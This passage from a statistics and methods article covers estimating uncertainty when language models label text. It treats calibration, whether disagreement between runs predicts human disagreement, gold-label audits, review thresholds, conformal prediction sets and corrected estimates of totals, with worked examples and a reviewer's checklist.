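- *Temperature scaling* flattens or sharpens all the distributions by the same amount, after sampling.
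- *Bias correction* subtracts each label's average excess. If a model returns "disapproval" 18 points too often, its share falls by 18 points everywhere, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to one.
- *Isotonic regression* learns a separate curve for each label that converts the model's share into a typical human share. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.

| JSD | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
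|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models. For Qwen3-8B, isotonic regression increased the divergence by 4% and bias correction increased it by 7.5%, while temperature scaling reduced it by less than 1%. After correction, the models' divergences were still far above RoBERTa's 0.299. The corrections require texts with several human labels each, and someone with enough such texts could train a classifier instead.

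Temperature scaling does little because it mainly changes how spread out the probabilities are overall. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, found the same limit when predicting how students' answers to multiple-choice questions were distributed across the options. They tested 18 models, using the temperature that best fitted the students' answers. Only a few very large models, on one set of questions, clearly beat a baseline that gave the right answer the same probability on every question. These results are a best case because the temperature was fitted and tested on the same questions.

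### Asking the model how people would vote

Instead of treating runs as if they were annotators, one can ask a model what percentage of annotators would choose each label. In 2024 this worked badly. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, compared it with ten runs and with averaged token probabilities, using GPT-3.5 Turbo on 101 texts from each of three datasets about offensive or abusive language. The figures show how far the model's share was from the annotators', in percentage points:

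| Dataset | Texts with full human agreement | Asking directly | Token probabilities, T = 0.8 | Ten runs, T = 0.8 | Ten runs, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Brexit | 69% | 36 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 86% | 20 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Tweets on several topics | 42% | 36 | 24 | 25 | 22 |

Sampling and token probabilities gave nearly the same results. The highest temperature improved results most where annotators disagreed most, but made them worse on the chatbot conversations, where annotators usually agreed.

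Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, reached the opposite conclusion about asking directly. In 95% of 120 matched comparisons on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, asking the model for the percentage tracked human disagreement better than running the model ten times. Asking predicted the majority label better in only 28% of the comparisons.

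Ni and colleagues used newer models than Pavlovic and Poesio, but their prompts also differed. In the sampling condition, Ni and colleagues asked for the *most likely* human label, whereas Pavlovic and Poesio had asked for a plain yes-or-no judgment. A model that predicted a 60-to-40 split among people should answer the first prompt with the majority label every time, so agreement between its runs would not measure the split. The comparison by Ni and colleagues is therefore good evidence for asking directly but weaker evidence against sampling.

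Ni and colleagues also found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than their ordinary counterparts on texts where annotators strongly disagreed, beating them in only 18% of comparisons. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step usually helped, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. It is unclear whether this finding still holds for current reasoning models.

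Newer work supports keeping more than one label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) obtained a probability for every category from three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on texts about media bias and hate speech. In all six comparisons, the probabilities were closer to the annotators' shares than a single label was. For Sonnet 5 on media bias, the JSD was 0.130 with the probabilities and 0.259 with a single label. A single label is easy to beat, though, because it always implies complete certainty.

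In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reflect annotator disagreement by rewarding it for stating a confidence close to the proportion of annotators who chose its label. They report better alignment with human disagreement and no loss of labeling performance.

Repeated runs still help when the model predicts percentages. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted either the distribution of annotators' labels or each annotator's own label. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, combined predictions for individual annotators into a distribution and got competitive results. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, had a model predict the whole distribution repeatedly and averaged the predictions, which reduced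 the error on all four datasets. Some of this reduction was guaranteed, because under their distance measures the averaged prediction can't be further from the truth than the individual predictions are on average.

Ruiz and colleagues also found that the predictions varied more on items where they were less accurate. Variation between runs separates two kinds of uncertainty that a plain label share mixes together. If five runs predict that 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62% of people would say "complaint", the model consistently predicts disagreement. If they predict 20%, 40%, 60%, 85% and 95%, the average is also 60%, but the model gives no stable estimate.

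### When split runs predict split annotators

Nakamura and colleagues tested directly whether disagreement between runs points to disagreement between people. Seven open-weight models labeled the 1,400 political texts ten times each at T = 1. The table gives the percentage of texts on which a model changed its label at least once:

| Model | People agreed | People disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
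| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The difference was statistically significant only for the first three models. Even among those, Qwen2.5 14B changed its label too rarely for the changes to identify many disputed texts. Mistral 7B changed its label fairly often, but almost as often on texts where people agreed as on texts where they disagreed.

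GPT-OSS 20B gave the clearest signal of human disagreement. The three annotators disagreed on 395 texts (28%). If the percentages in the table are averages over all the texts, the annotators disagreed on about 59% of the texts where GPT-OSS changed its label and about 21% of those where all ten of its runs agreed. For this model, split runs were a useful warning of disagreement, but unanimous runs were poor evidence that people would agree.

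Changing the prompt worked for more models than repeated runs did. Nakamura and colleagues created 64 versions of the prompt by including or leaving out parts of the instructions, such as the classification rules. For six of the seven models, labels varied significantly more between versions on texts that human annotators disagreed on. Those six included both Gemma models and Qwen2.5 7B, for which repeated runs had revealed almost nothing. Disagreement among the 13 models was also about three times as high on disputed texts as on the others.

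Researchers need to check, for each model and task, whether the items whose labels vary across runs are also the ones annotators disagree on. They can have at least three people independently label a random sample, then compare how often the model's labels vary on the items those people disagreed on and on the items they agreed on. If the two rates are similar, or the model's labels hardly ever vary, repeated runs can't identify disputed items.

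Annotators may disagree because the instructions are unclear. In one of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the category definitions with clearer rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the annotators, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

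## Using the intervals to accept, review or correct labels

Once the label definitions are clear, users can decide which of the model's labels to accept and which to check. They need gold labels for a random sample of items as well as the per-item intervals, because the intervals describe only the model's behavior.

In an invented example, a model labels 1,000 messages ten times each. All ten runs agree on 700 messages, and 8% of those labels are wrong. The runs split on the other 300, and 40% of their majority labels are wrong. That makes 56 + 120 = 176 wrong labels. If a person checks the 300 split messages and makes no mistakes, that corrects 120 errors and lowers the error rate from 17.6% to 5.6%. The other 56 errors remain because all ten runs agreed on the wrong label, so nobody checked those messages.

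Checking the split messages also doesn't show how many errors remain. The reviewer would find the same 120 errors whether 1% of the unanimous labels were wrong (7 errors) or 20% (140 errors). The unanimous group therefore needs its own audit.

### Auditing the unanimous items

In an audit, people label a random sample of the unanimous items without seeing the model's labels. The Wilson formula then gives an interval for the error rate, with items in place of runs. If 8% of the sampled labels turn out to be wrong, the results are:

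| Unanimous items checked | Wrong labels found | 95% interval for the error rate | Wrong labels among all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 3.2% to 18.8% | 22 to 132 |
| 100 | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% | 29 to 105 |
| 200 | 16 | 5.0% to 12.6% | 35 to 88 |
| 400 | 32 | 5.7% to 11.1% | 40 to 78 |

For an expected accuracy of 90%, Anglin gives a sample size of 145 items for a 95% interval that extends at most 5 percentage points on either side, and 562 items for one that extends at most 2.5 points. *IncompeBench*, a 2026 benchmark for music search, needed 385 items for a margin of 5 points because its sample-size formula assumed the worst case, an accuracy of 50%.

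These figures count only the items used in the estimate. A random sample of all 1,000 messages would need about 286 gold labels to include 200 unanimous messages. The other 86 would show how accurate the labels are at lower levels of agreement.

When the sample is a large part of the group, fewer items are enough. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) applies a finite population correction for this reason. Estimating an error rate of 8% to within 2 points normally takes 707 items, but in a group of only 700 it takes 352. More items are needed when several messages come from the same customer. The model may do unusually well or badly on one person's writing, so 200 messages from 50 customers contain less information than 200 messages from 200 customers.

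Labels can contain errors even when an audit finds none. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product descriptions, a person checked 100 labels on which 21 AI judges had all agreed. The person found no errors, but the Wilson interval for the error rate still extends to 3.7%. Agreement among 21 different judges is probably stronger evidence than agreement among repeated runs of one model.

Some audits oversample the categories that seem most doubtful, so they have to weight their results by category size. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of model labeling had agreed. Two labels were wrong, or 2.2% of the sample. Both were among 25 tasks from a category that contained 149 of the 1,400, so the weighted estimate is (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. The reviewers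 found no errors in 40 tasks from another category, but with so few tasks checked, the error rate there could be as high as 8.8%.

If a unanimous label conflicts with the gold label, the gold label may be wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), all usable answers from three models agreed on the same non-gold option for 134 of 1,500 image questions. The paper treats these as candidates for human review. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* also recommends reading the conflicting cases, since some come from annotators' oversights and others from unclear prompts.

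### Where to set the review threshold

Whether a label is worth checking depends on the cost of a check and the cost of an error. If p is the chance that the label is correct, accepting it costs (1 − p) × (cost of an error) on average. Accepting is cheaper than checking when:

p ≥ 1 − (cost of a check)/(cost of an error)

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, used a cost of 1 for a human check and 5 for a ticket sent to the wrong team, which puts the threshold at 0.80. In the example of 1,000 messages, unanimous labels have a 0.92 chance of being correct and split ones 0.60, so only the split ones need a check. If an error costs 20, the threshold rises to 0.95 and every message needs one:

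| Policy | Total cost if an error costs 5 | Total cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 880 | 3,520 |
| Check the 300 split messages | 580 | 1,420 |
| Check every message | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The costs also determine how large the audit must be. After an audit of 100 unanimous messages, the interval for their accuracy is 85% to 96%. If an error costs 5, accepting the labels is clearly right, because the whole interval is above the 80% threshold. But an error cost of 20 raises the threshold to 95%, which is inside the interval, so the audit is too small to determine whether to accept them.

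The per-item interval helps in deciding whether more runs are worthwhile. Suppose the gold labels show that labels with a share of at least 0.8 are safe to accept. An item whose label appears in 7 out of 10 runs has an interval from 0.40 to 0.89, so more runs could put its share on either side of the threshold. If the whole interval is below 0.8, more runs are unlikely to change the decision, and the item should go to a person.

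Having a person check only the doubtful labels saves little work when the classifier is weak. Gupta had four models sort 1,000 IT support tickets into eight categories, with and without examples, at T = 0. The best combination of model and prompt was right on 47.7%. After the models' stated confidence was adjusted to match their accuracy, seven of the eight combinations sent every ticket to a person at a threshold of 0.80, and the eighth accepted only 19. An ordinary classifier trained on 33,486 labeled tickets did far better. The prompts only named the categories, so definitions might have helped the language models.

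### Turning a label share into a chance of being correct

*Recalibration* uses gold labels to convert each label share into an estimated chance of being correct. The simplest method replaces each share with the accuracy observed at that share. *Isotonic regression* does the same, but whenever a higher share has a lower accuracy than the share below it, the two groups are merged. *Logistic regression*, often called Platt scaling in this context, fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

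ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × share

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fits the curve to the log-odds of the confidence. Log-odds don't work directly for label shares, because a share of 1.0 has infinite log-odds, so the formula above uses the share itself.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 messages, chosen at random, have gold labels, and that there are only two possible labels:

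| Majority share | Messages | Correct | Observed accuracy | Isotonic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 140 | 129 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Isotonic regression merges the groups at 0.9 and 0.8 because accuracy was lower at 0.9 than at 0.8. The logistic curve has a = −4.75 and b = 7.01. With a review threshold of 0.80, a system using the logistic estimate would accept the labels of messages with a share of 0.9, while one using the isotonic estimate would send those messages to a person. In this group, 13 of 20 labels were correct, which favors the isotonic estimate, but the sample is small and the Wilson interval for the accuracy is 0.43 to 0.82.

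Isotonic regression is risky in very small groups. If the only three messages at the highest share happen to be labelled correctly, it estimates a 100% chance that a label at that share is correct. Small groups are also a poor basis for changing labels automatically. At a share of 0.6, the minority label was right more often than the majority label, but the majority label's accuracy of 5 out of 13 has an interval from 0.18 to 0.64, so swapping the labels could easily make them worse.

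Recalibration can't separate messages with the same share. All 700 unanimous messages get an estimate of about 0.92, including the 56 with wrong labels. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every answer has a confidence of 0.9, but 20% of the answers are wrong because they confuse minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 makes the calibration perfect but only improves the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The rest of the error would disappear if the confidence depended on whether a question involved converting units.

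Gupta's results show the same limit. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of the models' stated confidence from 0.33–0.59 to 0.01–0.05, but changed the AUROC by at most 0.007. When given examples, GPT-4o-mini stated a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket. Recalibration changed this to 0.480 for every ticket, which was closer to the model's actual accuracy but didn't help in choosing which tickets to check.

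Identifying which unanimous labels are more likely to be wrong requires other information, such as token probabilities or a second model's label. The label itself can also help if unanimous "complaint" labels are wrong more often than unanimous "question" labels. More runs on messages without gold labels can't replace the gold labels.

### Sets that contain the correct label

Instead of estimating a chance for one label, *split conformal prediction* gives each item a set of labels and controls how often the sets contain the correct one. With 200 gold-labeled items and a target of 90%, it works like this:

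1. Run all the items, gold-labeled and new, with the same model, prompt, temperatures and number of runs.
2. Give each gold-labeled item a score of 1 minus the share of its *correct* label. If seven of ten runs returned the correct label, the score is 0.3. If none did, it is 1.
3. Sort the 200 scores. Multiply 201 by 0.9 to get 180.9, round up, and take the 181st smallest score as the threshold.
4. For each new item, include every label for which 1 minus its share is no greater than the threshold.

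The method assumes that the gold-labeled items and the new item are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new item's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201, so it has a 181/201 chance, or just over 90%, of being among the 181 smallest. Ties can only raise this chance. Rounding down to the 180th score would guarantee only 89.6%.

In the example with 200 gold-labeled messages, the 11 wrong unanimous labels have a score of 1. The seven wrong labels with a share of 0.9 have a score of 0.9, and the four with a share of 0.8 have a score of 0.8. Counting down from the top, the 181st smallest score is 0.8, so each set includes every label with a share of at least 0.2. On the 200 messages themselves, this gives:

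| Runs | Messages | Labels in the set | Sets with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 140 | Majority label | 129 (92%) |
| 9–1 | 20 | Majority label | 13 (65%) |
| 8–2, 7–3 or 6–4 | 40 | Both | 40 (100%) |
| All | 200 | | 182 (91%) |

The guarantee is an average over all items. Here the sets meet the 90% target overall but contain the correct label for only 65% of the messages that split 9–1. The average also includes the 40 sets that contain both labels and so can't be wrong. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) uses a rule that accepts a label if it is the only one in its set and sends the item for review if the set has two. In this example, the rule would accept 160 labels, of which 142 (89%) are right. This is slightly below the target because the guarantee doesn't apply to the accepted labels alone.

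The guarantee also applies only to the average coverage over possible gold-labeled samples. With 200 gold labels and no ties, the true coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

The same paper calculates a separate threshold for each true label, so good coverage of a common label can't hide poor coverage of a rare one. Each label then needs its own gold-labeled items, and a label with fewer than nine has no usable threshold for a 90% target.

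Exchangeability fails if the gold labels come from January's messages, the new items come from June's, and the messages have changed in between. Rewording only the new questions may also break exchangeability and invalidate the guarantee, whereas rewording the gold-labelled and new questions in the same way preserves it (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026, *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*).

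Researchers have built such sets from sampled answers alone since at least *API Is Enough* (2024), which used each response's frequency in place of its probability. Many responses had the same frequency, so the paper added two finer measures of uncertainty to break the ties. *C-GRPO* (2026) breaks ties with a random number. Its score is the total share of all labels more common than the correct one, plus a random fraction of the correct label's share.

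Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, used 1 minus the correct answer's share of the samples as the score. They drew 20 answers per question at T = 1 from six small open-weight models on four multiple-choice datasets. Averaged over 100 random splits into calibration and test questions, the rate at which the prediction sets missed the correct answer stayed within the target for each subject. Small models at T = 1 probably spread their answers over several options, which makes the correct one more likely to appear at least once.

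### When the correct label never appears

If the correct label is missing from all ten runs for 20 or more of the 200 gold-labeled items, the 181st smallest score is 1. Every set then contains every permitted label, including labels that no run returned, so the sets always contain the correct label but are useless. In the example, the correct label never appeared for 11 messages. That is few enough for a 90% target, but a 95% target uses the 191st smallest score, which is 1.

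This could easily happen with recent models. In Cook and Song's test, Gemma 4 31B made unanimous errors on well over a tenth of the texts, so a 90% target would have put every permitted label in every set.

Leaving out labels that no run returned keeps the sets small, but coverage then falls short of the target. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) shows that coverage can't exceed the share of items whose correct answer appears among the samples. With 50 sampled answers per question and a target of 90%, average coverage was 65%. On one set of difficult factual questions, Qwen3-8B's samples included the correct answer for only 36.7% of the questions, and coverage was also 36.7%. Larger models helped only a little, raising the share of questions with a correct answer among the samples from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B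 across all the datasets. These questions were open-ended, so the problem should be smaller when there are only a few labels.

Dropping the gold-labeled items whose correct label never appeared doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee then covers only new items whose correct label did appear, and nobody can tell which those are. Azizi trained a classifier to predict them from the question alone, but coverage still averaged only 74% on the questions it selected.

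### Totals and trends

Many users want to know what share of messages are complaints, or whether that share is rising, and don't need every label to be right. A few human labels can correct the model's estimate of that share even if most of its individual errors remain.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 messages and calls 40% of them complaints. People label a random 500 and find that the model wrongly called 40 of them complaints and missed 10 real ones. The model overcounted by 30 out of 500, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 34%. The three possible intervals are:

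| Labels used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 model labels | 40% | 39% to 41% |
| 500 human labels | About 34% | About ±4 points |
| Both | 34% | About ±3 points |

The interval from the model's labels alone is the narrowest, but it excludes the corrected estimate because it ignores the model's tendency to overcount.

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, improve on this by choosing which texts people label. In their method, called *confidence-driven inference*, the model labels every text and states its confidence. As human labels come in, the software learns how the model's errors relate to its confidence, and gives texts with a higher expected error a higher chance of human labeling. For a proportion, the estimate is the average over all texts of:

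λM + (H − λM) × D/π

M is the model's label and H is the human label, each 1 or 0. D is 1 if a person labeled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing that text for human labeling. Dividing by π corrects for the uneven selection. For example, if people check all 300 split messages and a random 70 of the 700 unanimous ones, each unanimous message they check counts ten times. They would find five or six errors among the 70, which corresponds to about 56 errors among all 700.

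The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model's labels. The software chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so in large samples poor labels can't make the estimate less precise than it would be without them. The interval is valid in large samples however poor the model's labels or confidence are, provided that every text has some chance of being selected for human checking. This guarantee fails if people never check the texts on which all the model's sampled labels agree.

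Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on five quantities from studies of politeness, global-warming headlines and political bias. With 500 human labels, the method was as precise as using about 650 to 2,100 human labels alone. Its 90% intervals contained the value from the full human-labeled dataset in 91% to 97% of trials. Intervals from the model's labels alone contained that value in 0% to 90% of trials. The 0% came from the global-warming headlines, where the model agreed with people best (a kappa of 0.57) but its labels reversed the direction of the relationship being studied. The experiments used the model's stated confidence, so it is unclear how much precision label shares would add.

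Even a small error rate can create a false trend. If a model calls every message about a bill a complaint, and such messages become more common during the year, complaints will seem to rise even if they don't. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model with 95% accuracy can still distort a result if its errors are related to the variables under study. People should therefore label some messages from every period being compared. Latent class models can estimate totals without human labels, but the estimates depend on assumptions that can't be checked without them.

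### A reviewer's checklist

Published studies often leave out information that a reviewer needs to judge the labels. *OLAF* (2025), a proposal for more rigorous annotation with language models in software engineering, notes that prompts, model versions and sampling settings are often missing. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported performance figures for language models, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that several studies didn't report how well the people who assigned their gold labels agreed with each other.

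| What to check | What the report should state | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the interval | Whether it covers the model's label probability for one item, the chance that a label is correct, or a total for the dataset | "95% confident that the label is right", based only on repeated runs |
| Temperatures | Every temperature and the number of runs at each, or that the model doesn't accept the setting | The range across temperatures presented as a confidence interval |
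| Runs | Valid runs per item, and any rule for stopping early | Label shares without counts |
| Invalid answers | How many there were, and a rule for them written in advance | Repeated calls until a label appears |
| Model version | The dated version, provider, prompt and dates of the calls | Only a general model name |
| Gold-label check | How the items were sampled, how well annotators agreed, and accuracy with an interval at each level of agreement | No check of the unanimous items |

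A reviewer should also ask whether a different prompt would change the conclusion. In Camuffo and colleagues' tests, choices such as the model or the wording of the prompt shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Camuffo and colleagues also advise against relying on a model's labels for decisions about individuals that require human accountability, such as hiring or clinical diagnosis.

A short statement could cover most of the checklist for the 1,000 messages: "We labeled each message ten times at T = 1 with one dated model version, and all 10,000 answers were valid. The ten labels were the same for 700 messages. Two people independently labeled a random 200 of these and found 16 wrong labels (8%, 95% interval 5.0% to 12.6%). We checked the other 300 messages by hand."
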